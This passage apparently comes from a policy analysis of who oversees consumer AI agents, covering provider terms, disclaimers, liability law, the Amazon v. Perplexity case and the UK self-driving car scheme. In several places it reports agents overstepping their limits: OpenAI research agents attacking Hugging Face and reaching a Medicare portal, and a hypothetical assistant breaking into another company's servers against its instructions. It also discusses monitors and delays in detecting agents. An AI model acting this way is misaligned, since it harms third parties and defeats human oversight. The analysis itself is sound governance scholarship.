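Connecting other services adds more contracts. OpenAI makes users "solely responsible" for the actions they take through apps that link ChatGPT to outside websites. Users must not enable an app unless they know and trust the service behind it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. If the woman's agent used an airline, a hotel and a payment service, she would have to review six documents first, two for each service. OpenAI may review or remove such apps but accepts no obligation to do so.

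OpenAI also lets people build and share customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. The builder is "solely responsible" for the GPT's configuration and for any output based on it, while the person who uses the GPT is "solely" responsible for actions taken through its connected apps. Two people can therefore have sole responsibility for the same mistake. Both clauses can hold because the builder's applies only "as between you and OpenAI". Each person has agreed with OpenAI that the loss is not OpenAI's, but they have agreed nothing with each other, and the terms do not determine which of them should have been overseeing the GPT.

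### When every company disclaims

IMDA's working group worried that if each company in the chain can avoid responsibility by warning the next one that agents are unpredictable, the end user will end up with all of the risk. The group asked whether disclaimers should at some point stop having effect. It expected parties with more bargaining power to push risk onto those with less, usually consumers. A disclaimer may also affect a negligence claim, because it can bear on whether the company owed a duty of care.

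But the group also considered contracts an efficient way to decide in advance who bears which risk. In its example, a company whose staff review its agents' purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. An article on the legal website Mondaq lists other terms that businesses and AI vendors can negotiate, including audit rights, insurance, security duties and compensation for an agent's unauthorised actions. Vendors may also make human oversight a condition of the contract.

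This is a good argument for contracts between firms. The right to cancel makes the weekly reviewer a real overseer, because on Friday she can still undo a mistake the agent made on Monday. OpenAI's section 14 makes consumers responsible for reviewing purchases but gives them no right to cancel, so they have to hope the shop or their bank will help.

Firms can also put a price on a known risk, such as duplicate orders. A warning that an agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions", as in the terms of the group's hypothetical Company Y, is too vague for anyone to price. The group wanted disclosures that end users could understand, and thought developers should not overstate an agent's reliability and then rely on sweeping disclaimers. It left the proper limits of disclaimers for further study.

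### Whether a clause can create an overseer

A contract can make a user the overseer, but she also needs the understanding, means and time to oversee the agent. Section 14 is reasonable to the extent that she has these. She can set a spending limit for the agent, disconnect an account it does not need, and read its emails before they go out if the product allows it. But she cannot detect a failure that the product does not show her, or depend on an instruction that the agent ignores, as Alice's agent did. Under the Service terms, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise accounts may have access to logs. The terms contain no equivalent for consumers, who have to rely on whatever record the product displays.

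A less prominent provision in OpenAI's Terms of Use may do more to create an overseer, in this case the employer. If an employee opens an account with a work email address, OpenAI may, after notice, add it to the employer's business account. The employer's administrator can then see the account's content and restrict or remove the employee's access. The provision doesn't cover accounts opened with a private address.

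A consumer who neglects her duty to supervise faces few direct consequences under the contract. Only businesses promise to reimburse OpenAI for claims by third parties. OpenAI can suspend a consumer whose use could cause harm, but the terms do not provide for checking whether she reviewed her agent's actions. The supervision clause will probably matter most after an accident, when OpenAI can cite it against a user who wants compensation.

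A stranger whom the agent harms has not accepted any of these terms. Contracts between businesses and vendors do not bind consumers or regulators either, as Mondaq notes, and courts may scrutinise a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company that supplied employers with AI software for screening candidates. A federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. The ruling did not establish that Workday was liable, but it required the company to defend itself against someone who was not its customer. Regulators can also sue directly, as Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

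Consumer law may void the clause even for the person who accepted it. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. IMDA points to Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, which bars a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The business can exclude liability for other losses caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable.

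It is uncertain how a court would apply either law to an agent. A court would probably uphold a term that required the consumer to give clear instructions. A term that made her pay for everything the agent did, even things she had forbidden, would be much easier to challenge. If she won, she would regain her claim against the provider, but nobody would be watching the agent even then.

### Laws that override disclaimers

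The EU's revised Product Liability Directive restricts disclaimers more directly. It will apply to AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless, and it cannot use a contract to exclude or limit that liability to the injured person. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

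The directive covers injury, property damage, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. If a defective agent deleted a family's photographs, its provider could not rely on terms that made the family responsible for the agent's actions. The provider could still argue that the family had supervised the agent badly, because a court may reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the price of a ticket that an agent bought for the wrong weekend. It also excludes open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so it would not cover the loss if a volunteer's free, open-source agent deleted someone's photographs.

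California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not invalidate disclaimers. It covers users as well as developers, so neither a consumer nor the company that sold her the agent can use this defence. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. A provider can therefore blame the user for poor supervision, and a clause like section 14 would help it do so.

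The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it did not put reasonable safeguards in place despite knowing, or having reason to know, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. The attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either.

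Existing hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct. Dickinson Wright considers this hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The bill had not passed when the firm wrote on 9 November, and its prospects are uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation.

If the bill passed, a developer could not use its terms of service to transfer its criminal liability to a customer, but the customer might also be liable. Hawley wrote in an op-ed, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that his legislation would "make users liable when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Whether a user was reckless would depend largely on what she knew about the risk. A prosecutor might cite the provider's warnings, which she accepted with the rest of the terms, as evidence that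 she knew about it.

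## Providers and platforms that can watch and stop a consumer's agent

OpenAI's terms require a consumer to supervise her agent, but OpenAI built most of the controls she would use and keeps others for itself. When she is asleep or has stopped paying attention, OpenAI may be the only party that can still see and stop the agent. A company in that position is a residual overseer, meaning that it oversees the agent in practice because nobody else is obliged or able to.

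### What the provider of a hosted agent controls

A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which works in a browser on OpenAI's servers. Suppose the woman planning a weekend in Lisbon asks the agent to book it. OpenAI has trained the agent to ask her before it completes a purchase or sends an email. On some sensitive sites, such as her webmail, it works only while she watches, and pauses if she goes to another page or stops responding. It should refuse certain tasks, including bank transfers. When a site wants a password, she can take over the browser and type it herself.

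Other controls don't involve the consumer. Automated monitors check for web pages containing instructions aimed at the agent, and for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI can also suspend or ban the consumer's account.

A pause enforced by the surrounding software is more dependable than a model trained to ask before a purchase, because the model can fail to ask. Alice's assistant had this weakness too. OpenAI's January 2025 system card for Operator, the forerunner of ChatGPT agent, reports a test on 607 risky tasks in which the model asked for confirmation 92 per cent of the time when it should have. At that rate, an agent that took 50 such steps a year would take about four of them without asking.

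A provider can also choose looser controls, since OpenAI's terms don't promise that its dots will wait for approval.

### What a model company sees of a self-hosted agent

If the woman ran OpenClaw on her own laptop with a commercial model, the model company would see much less. At each step the agent sends the model her request, a record of the steps so far and any text it has just gathered, and the model replies with what to do next. The company can read a hotel's web page or an email the agent passes on. It can't see her screen, and it learns what a click did only if the agent includes the result in its next message. It also can't add an approval button, because it didn't write OpenClaw.

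A model provider can refuse a single request or close the account, but only if it recognises a problem. If a consumer's agent used one company's model for planning and another's for reading web pages, each company would see only part of the task, and perhaps neither would see enough to recognise the problem.

Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent, falls between the two types. The browser runs on the user's machine, but its assistant sends pictures of the browser window to Perplexity's servers and needs their instructions to navigate the site. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, Perplexity told the appeals court that it encrypts these pictures in transit and deletes them within 30 days. Perplexity can therefore view the pictures and stop the assistant by not sending instructions. Unlike the company that supplies an OpenClaw owner's model,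 Perplexity also wrote the assistant, so it can decide when the assistant must ask for approval and whether it identifies itself to websites.

### What EU law asks of providers

The AI Act doesn't require any of these controls for a holiday booking, which is not a high-risk use. It has other rules for providers, including providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act includes a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission sets four conditions for this duty. The software must be an AI system, be designed for a genuine two-way exchange, communicate directly, and do so with a human being. If a consumer copies her agent's draft message to a hotel into her own email, the exchange is no longer direct and the duty doesn't apply.

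The last condition means that an agent doesn't have to identify itself to a shop's server, though the server is often the only thing it deals with. A person who finds out that she is talking to a machine still doesn't learn who can stop it.

The Act also prohibits AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and the European Commission notes that providers may need to build safeguards into their agents to comply. This would matter if an agent persuaded a lonely pensioner to buy things he couldn't afford, but it would help little with a break-in to Z's servers.

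Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the agent separately, and each company has its own duties. The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. A model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations or if the Commission designates it, partly based on how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. The model's provider must then assess and reduce the risks, including those that arise when people use the model as an agent.

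A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. Its suggested safeguards include tools to monitor incidents among agents and ways to identify models. Under the code, a provider should also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved, so a provider that notices late can still report on time.

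These duties concern the model in general, so a provider could test it for dangerous autonomy, add safeguards and report incidents promptly without checking what one consumer's agent was doing. Any oversight by OpenAI of the Lisbon booking is therefore largely voluntary.

### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave a reason to make that choice a duty. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take precautions as long as they cost less than the accidents they prevent, which lowers the combined cost of accidents and precautions to society.

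Suppose an agent has a million users, and its provider could spend €5 million a year, or €5 per user, on a control that stops the agent from entering any account its user hasn't approved. If each user instead spent ten minutes a month reading a record of what the agent had done, and her time was worth €10 an hour, the yearly cost would be €20 per user. She would also read the record only after the agent had entered the account, and might not understand it. These figures are invented, but the provider's cost would stay the same however many people used the agent, whereas every new user would have to do her own reading.

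A ticket for the wrong weekend, by contrast, is easier for the woman to catch than for the provider. She can check two dates on a confirmation screen in five seconds, while the provider would have to know her plans, her husband's shifts and whether she had changed her mind since Tuesday. Under Calabresi's argument, the provider is therefore responsible for break-ins and runaway spending, and the user for checking that the agent has done what she wanted. The provider must still show her the dates before the agent pays.

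A website can sometimes check an agent's actions with even less effort. For example, an online shop can ask for a fresh security code before it ships an expensive order to a new address, whether a person or an agent placed it.

Calabresi was writing about liability, not oversight. A liable provider will probably watch more closely, but it might also buy insurance or withdraw the product. A legislator who wanted oversight could require it directly, just as financial regulators require brokers to check their customers' automated orders.

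Being able to prevent harm with little effort is also not enough for oversight. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, authority to act, and procedures for passing on problems and fixing them. The provider of a hosted agent has the power, and its own terms usually give it the authority. It also has much of the information, but not what the user is trying to achieve.

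### What the provider doesn't know and perhaps shouldn't

Suppose someone asks an agent to log in to an old man's pension account, change the contact address and move the payments to another bank. The user may be his daughter, who has looked after his finances since his stroke, or a nephew who is robbing him. The agent would make the same clicks for both, so a provider that blocks the task to stop the nephew would also block the daughter. Requiring the user's approval wouldn't prevent the theft, because the nephew would give it.

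This objection is serious when a task's lawfulness depends on who gave permission, but it is weaker when the agent departs from its instructions. A provider doesn't need to know why Alice wanted to book a class to see that her assistant shouldn't break into a cloud company to do it. Providers can therefore catch disobedient agents more easily than they can catch dishonest users.

Catching either requires records, and a personal agent's records are intimate. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the logs that make an agent accountable can also amount to surveillance, and others with access may use them for new purposes. The researchers suggest keeping routine data for less time than evidence of an incident, limiting who can open incident records, and disclosing only the parts each investigator needs.

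On 27 November 2026, two Californians filed a proposed class action alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even after they had turned off a setting, which was supposed to prevent this. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, one had used Comet for online banking and to research medical conditions, and the other to research legal strategy in child custody proceedings. They sued on behalf of people who had not opened the browser's assistant.

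These are allegations, and International Business Times UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that Perplexity had filed no response by 30 November. The complaint doesn't establish that Perplexity used the addresses for profiling or advertising. But a duty to watch agents would give every provider a respectable reason to collect such data. To get oversight without surveillance, legislators would have to limit the duty to when the agent is working and forbid companies to use the records for anything but oversight.

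Some designs reduce the conflict. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its personal agent, Muse, can use a customer's password from secure storage without seeing it. Amazon disputes how Muse handles credentials. If Meta is right, a record of the agent's work need not contain the password.

The number of tasks is also a problem. Suppose ten million people each give an agent five tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 is dangerous. That makes 500 dangerous tasks out of 50 million each day. A monitor that caught 95 per cent of these and wrongly flagged one harmless task in a thousand would raise about 50,500 alarms a day, of which 475 would be real. Checking all the alarms at four minutes each would take about 3,400 hours, or about 420 eight-hour shifts.

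No provider is likely to employ that many people, so software would decide most cases. If it suspended every flagged account, it would lock out more than 100 innocent users for each dangerous task. Pausing the agent and asking the user would do less damage. This would also stop an agent that had disobeyed the user, but not one that was helping the user steal.

If the law required providers and platforms to supervise consumers' agents, a few companies would decide what millions of people may delegate. For example, a user whose agent won't make bank transfers has to send money to her sister herself, even though the transfer is lawful. Some of these companies also compete with companies whose agents they would supervise. Amazon sells AI agents and runs a shop that other companies want their agents to use. A duty to supervise would give such a company more control over its competitors' customers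 unless the law also limited the grounds on which it could refuse them.

### How quickly OpenAI noticed its own agents

The cheapest-preventer argument assumes that a provider that can see an agent will notice when it goes wrong. The best evidence from 2026 casts doubt on this, but it concerns agents that OpenAI was running itself, with no tasks from consumers.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised parts of its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI called it "the most severe activity of this kind" it had identified from its models and said an internal research model was mainly responsible.

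The second delay was longer. An OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. In another case, the software registry RubyGems had to suspend new sign-ups in May during an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents. OpenAI has said that it is investigating and has notified "dozens of third parties" about what its agents did.

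OpenAI had advantages here that it wouldn't have with a consumer's agent. It had set the work, so it knew the purpose, and it could inspect its own research without invading a customer's privacy. It still took nine days in one case and more than six weeks in another, so it can't be relied on to spot Alice's assistant at midnight.

There are reasons to expect better of consumer products, though. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack on models that resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and consumer tasks such as booking a holiday are easier than most research problems. A consumer's agent can also stop and ask its user, who may complain if something looks wrong. The public hears more often about failures a provider missed than about ones it stopped within a minute, so these cases can't show how quickly OpenAI usually notices. Still, they show that a provider that runs an agent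 on its own servers may not oversee it promptly.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Z might likewise have noticed strange activity on its servers before Company Y did. So a provider that wants to learn of such incidents sooner should make it easy for outsiders to report them and have someone on duty to respond. Once alerted, the provider is much more useful than any user, because it can suspend every copy of the agent rather than just the user's own.

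### Amazon, Perplexity and the customer between them

So far, the shop has been a possible victim or an extra safeguard. Amazon claims the larger role of deciding whether another company's agent may enter its store at all.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. In a letter of October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of making it harder to manage security risks by preventing Amazon from identifying the agent. It also complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

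Comet could have identified itself as an agent in its user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends to a website, but Perplexity chose not to do this. Amazon could have used such a label to block Comet. Perplexity's choice protected its users' access but made it harder for Amazon to tell whether a person or an agent was shopping.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It won an injunction in March 2026, but this never took effect because the appeals court suspended it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The same court set the injunction aside on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling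 on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

The case depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity had, because Perplexity's servers directed an assistant that behaved like a human shopper. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at the checkout without making Apple the shopper. It also pointed out that its servers never connected to Amazon's, because all the data passed through the customer's machine.

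In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court, did not fully accept either side's comparisons. An earlier case helped Amazon because the court had held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. But the court in that case had assumed, without examining the point, that Power Ventures gained access. Perplexity relied on a case about a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to its users, but Comet's assistant appears to do more.

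The court therefore went back to the wording of the statute, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. Because the assistant is a tool and not a person, either the customer or Perplexity had to be the one using it to gain access, and the court held, on the evidence before it, that it was the customer. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Smith added that because the statute is mainly a criminal one, courts should resolve doubts about its meaning against liability. He also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers accomplices to a crime.

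This is a reasonable reading of a law against hacking, but a poor guide to who oversees an agent. The customer started the task, but Perplexity received the pictures and sent the instructions. Smith seems to have recognised the difference. He limited the ruling to access under these statutes. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) and whether, on other facts, it might exercise enough control to count as entering Amazon's servers itself.

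The ruling may be less useful to a company that runs agents for its own purposes. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under the same California law over what its agents did. OpenAI can't point to a customer who sent its research agents to Hugging Face. It can still argue that it didn't know what they were doing, since the law covers only knowing access.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). But Smith had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon relied on them.

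On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

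The comparison is partly fair, because a shop has to deal with an agent's mistaken orders and security risks, and so has good reason to want to know when an agent is using its site. However, a delivery app advertises the restaurant's food to strangers, while Muse acts for someone who already has an Amazon account. Amazon also earns money from advertising to people who browse its store, and Perplexity has argued that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements. Requiring agents to identify themselves would let shops manage the risks, but a right to exclude any agent for any reason would also let them keep out competitors.

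Amazon also returned to court over Comet, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had dismissed part of the suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

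Amazon hasn't proved those claims. To win under the hacking laws, it will presumably have to show that Perplexity played a more direct part on those devices than the appeals court found in August. Under that ruling, a customer who sends Comet to Amazon is the one who accesses the store, and the agent may be breaking her agreement with Amazon. She may not know that Amazon has objected, because Perplexity decides whether to tell her.

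## The user-in-charge of a self-driving car in British law

The American appeals court in Perplexity's case held that the customer was the one using the shopping assistant, although Perplexity's servers were directing it. The British Parliament has mostly made the opposite choice for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is not responsible for how the car drives while an approved self-driving feature is on. A company is responsible instead. The user-in-charge keeps some of a driver's duties and may have to take the wheel again.

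The scheme comes from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. They reviewed the subject for four years and published their joint report on 26 January 2022 (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025, *Implementing the umbrella scheme for AVs on public roads*). It recommended giving the user-in-charge immunity, making a company responsible for the driving, and requiring a licensed operator for vehicles with nobody in charge. Parliament adopted all three recommendations.

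### How a car gets authorisation

A car must first pass the self-driving test in section 1, which requires one of its features to be able to drive it autonomously, safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A system that is safe only while a person watches the road therefore fails the test. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to make human oversight possible, whereas the British test requires the car to be safe without it.

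The transport secretary will judge safety against a statement of principles, which must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade association's response to the draft statement, calls this materially higher than the standard of the average driver. The draft's ten principles are based on how a car behaves on the road, not on numerical targets.

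Authorisation covers particular features of a car. For each one, the transport secretary must specify how to switch it on and off, where and in what conditions it can drive, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. Wright and colleagues take two examples from the government's notes on the Act. A "motorway chauffeur" drives for only part of a journey, so it needs a person who can drive the rest. A self-driving airport shuttle bus can complete its whole route, so it doesn't need a user-in-charge.

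Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, which will be listed in a public register. This company has general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test. It must be of good repute, be competent and have enough money. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the money is for software updates throughout the car's life, dealing with regulators and any penalties.

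Wright and colleagues describe the company as primarily responsible for the driving offences from which the user is immune. This is slightly imprecise, because the company is not prosecuted for those offences in the driver's place. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they require, and a senior manager who consented to this is also guilty.

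### What the user-in-charge still has to do

Section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets three conditions for being a user-in-charge. The car must have an authorised feature of the right type, the feature must be on, and the person must be in the car and "in position to exercise control" of it without controlling it. Section 47 gives that person immunity from offences arising from the way the car is driven, including its use of signals and lights. The immunity can continue after the person takes over. If the car hands back control when a crash is already unavoidable, the user is not guilty, because a careful and competent driver could not have prevented it either.

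Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations. The user is responsible once the time to respond to a proper demand to take over has run out. He is also responsible if he walks away from a badly parked car, or if the car enters a toll road or London's congestion zone and nobody pays. Finally, he is responsible if the feature is running outside its authorised conditions because of tampering that he did or knew about.

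For all other purposes, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver. He must therefore have insurance and a licence, and be under the limits for alcohol and drugs. According to the Department for Transport, he must also stay awake and in the driving seat, but he need not watch the road. He can use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off if he has to take over, but he cannot use his mobile phone. Under section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, he commits an offence if he switches the feature on when it would be obvious to a careful user that the car's condition makes this dangerous.

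A "transition demand" is the warning that the user-in-charge must take control. Section 7 requires rules to ensure that anyone who might legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the warning, and that the user has enough time to prepare and take control. During that time, the car must keep driving safely and legally. When the time runs out, it must give a further alert and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

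The Act does not fix the length of this period. A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop. A draft UN regulation on automated driving would leave manufacturers to justify their own figure. Ten seconds may be too short for someone absorbed in a film. The department published a simulator study of 97 people on this question in January 2025, but in December was still asking for evidence on how safely people resume control.

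### A drive down the M40

Suppose a man is watching a film while his car drives itself on a motorway. The car's self-driving feature is authorised only for dry weather, with a transition period of ten seconds. It starts to rain, and he ignores the car's demand to take over. The car hits a van ten seconds after the transition period ends.

| Time | What is happening | Who answers for the way the car drives |
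|---|---|---|
| 7:05 | He drives onto the motorway | He does, as an ordinary driver |
| 7:10 | He switches the feature on | The company, to the regulator |
| 7:40:00 | The car issues a transition demand because of the rain | Still the company |
| 7:40:10 | The period ends and the car gives a further alert | He does, if the car then handles his silence safely |
| 7:40:20 | The car hits the van | He or the company, depending on what the car did after 7:40:10 |

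If the car kept its speed and ran into the back of the van, it failed to deal safely with a user who had not responded. Section 48(2) then preserves the user's immunity, and the company has broken the terms of its authorisation. If instead the car slowed down with its hazard lights on, as those terms required, and the van hit it because nobody had steered the car onto the hard shoulder, the user is responsible in the same way as a driver who did nothing.

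In a criminal trial, the man would have to prove that he was the user-in-charge. If he produced enough evidence that the car had handled his silence unsafely, the prosecution would have to disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. Much of the evidence would be in the car's data. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to this data as one of the most significant unsettled issues for insurers, who need to know whether the person or the system was in control.

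The van driver can be compensated before that question is answered. Under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, the car's insurer pays for accidents that the car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whichever company was at fault.

The four questions have unusually clear answers for most of this drive. The authorisation sets the limits, the car's equipment monitors the road, and the company answers to the regulator. The man can stop the car at any time, but he has no duty to look up until the car issues a demand.

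### Journeys with nobody in charge

A car with a no-user-in-charge feature can travel empty or with only passengers. Section 53 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence to use a vehicle on a road when nobody is controlling it or in a position to do so, unless an authorised feature of this type is on and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. The man on the M40 might commit this offence if he fell asleep, because he would arguably no longer be in a position to control the car.

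The licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* gives the example of a lorry that travels between two distribution centres overnight, meets a situation it can't resolve, and comes to a controlled stop. The company behind the driving system must ensure that the lorry can drive safely. The operator must have arrangements for deciding what happens next, which may include remote assistance.

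Under the Act, however, a journey counts as "overseen" if the operator is subject to licensing requirements for it, whether or not anyone is watching a screen. The value of this oversight will depend on requirements that the government has yet to write. A safe stop will also not be enough in every emergency. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that the committee heard no convincing proposals for protecting a passenger who is assaulted or taken ill.

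### What is in force

Almost none of this applies yet. A copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* updated to June 2026 marks all of Part 1, on authorisation and operators, as not in force. The transport secretary can't authorise any car until the statement of safety principles takes effect, and in October 2026 it was still a draft awaiting Parliament's approval. Without an authorised car, nobody can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity in section 47. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, and techUK expects the remaining consultation around the turn of the year.

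The main part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 now in use covers permits for passenger services. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that most of these rules came into force on 15 May 2026. The government grants the permits, but needs Transport for London's consent for services in the capital. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers two smaller changes already in force, which extend the existing offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts so that they also apply to a vehicle's software.

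Uber began offering limited rides in self-driving cars from the British company Wayve in September 2026. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports that a safety driver still sits in the front.

### An agent that books a trip overnight

Suppose a similar law covered AI agents, and the woman going to Lisbon left hers to book the trip while she slept. A public authority would already have tested the agent's booking feature and authorised it under certain conditions, such as booking only flights and hotels from listed websites, spending no more than €600, and using one card. The agent might have to meet the standard of a careful and competent human travel agent, who gets the dates right and doesn't try passwords the customer never provided. Company Y's terms for Alice's assistant were not this kind of authorisation, because Y was approving its own product.

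The woman would then answer for what she requested, including any mistake in the dates, and the company for how the agent carried it out. If she typed the right weekend and the agent booked another, the company would be responsible, and a court would have less need to ask how closely a reasonable non-technical user should have watched the agent. However, section 47 gives immunity only from criminal offences, and booking the wrong weekend isn't a crime, so the 2018 Act on insurance is the better model for most of an agent's mistakes.

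The nearest thing to a transition demand is an approval step, but an ordinary phone notification has no deadline, no second alert and no defined result if the user doesn't answer. Suppose that at 2 a.m., while the user is asleep, the agent finds the last cheap seat, which the airline will hold for 15 minutes. A few seconds' warning may be enough for a driver, who has to be awake, but she would need until morning to "prepare to assume" control. The agent would have to let the seat go, and she might pay €80 more for another. If the agent bought the seat anyway, the company could not fairly rely on an unanswered message that she had no chance to see.

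A licensed operator could spare her the choice between staying awake and losing the seat. The provider of a hosted agent is the obvious candidate, and it would need staff on duty at night who could pause the agent, cancel a booking or telephone her. Suppose a million people left agents running, and one agent in a thousand reported a problem that it couldn't resolve. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 cases would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, which a company with a million customers could afford. But the British operator must also detect problems, and an agent may not report its own misconduct. For example, Alice's assistant broke into Z's servers without waking anyone first.

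If the woman ran OpenClaw on her laptop, there would be no operator to license unless she paid a company to monitor it. A literal copy of section 53 would make it a crime to leave the agent running overnight. Two years in prison would be an absurd penalty for a hotel booking, though it may suit someone who sends an empty lorry down a motorway with nobody responsible for it. A legislator could instead ban companies from selling agents for unattended payments without a licensed operator.

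### Interface's five levels

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), published by the European think tank Interface in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses British law on self-driving cars as a model for liability for AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels by how general their functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how they act, and which tools and environments they can reach.

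At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and the user keeps most of the liability. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to the companies that build the agent. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and those companies bear more of the liability. Interface groups the model developer with everyone else who shapes the agent, and would often hold them jointly responsible so that a victim doesn't have to work out who was at fault.

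Interface also expects the levels to change what companies sell. Strict liability might be justified for level 5 agents, while a level 4 agent with adequate built-in checks, such as approval for transactions, might avoid it. This would give companies a reason to add the checks.

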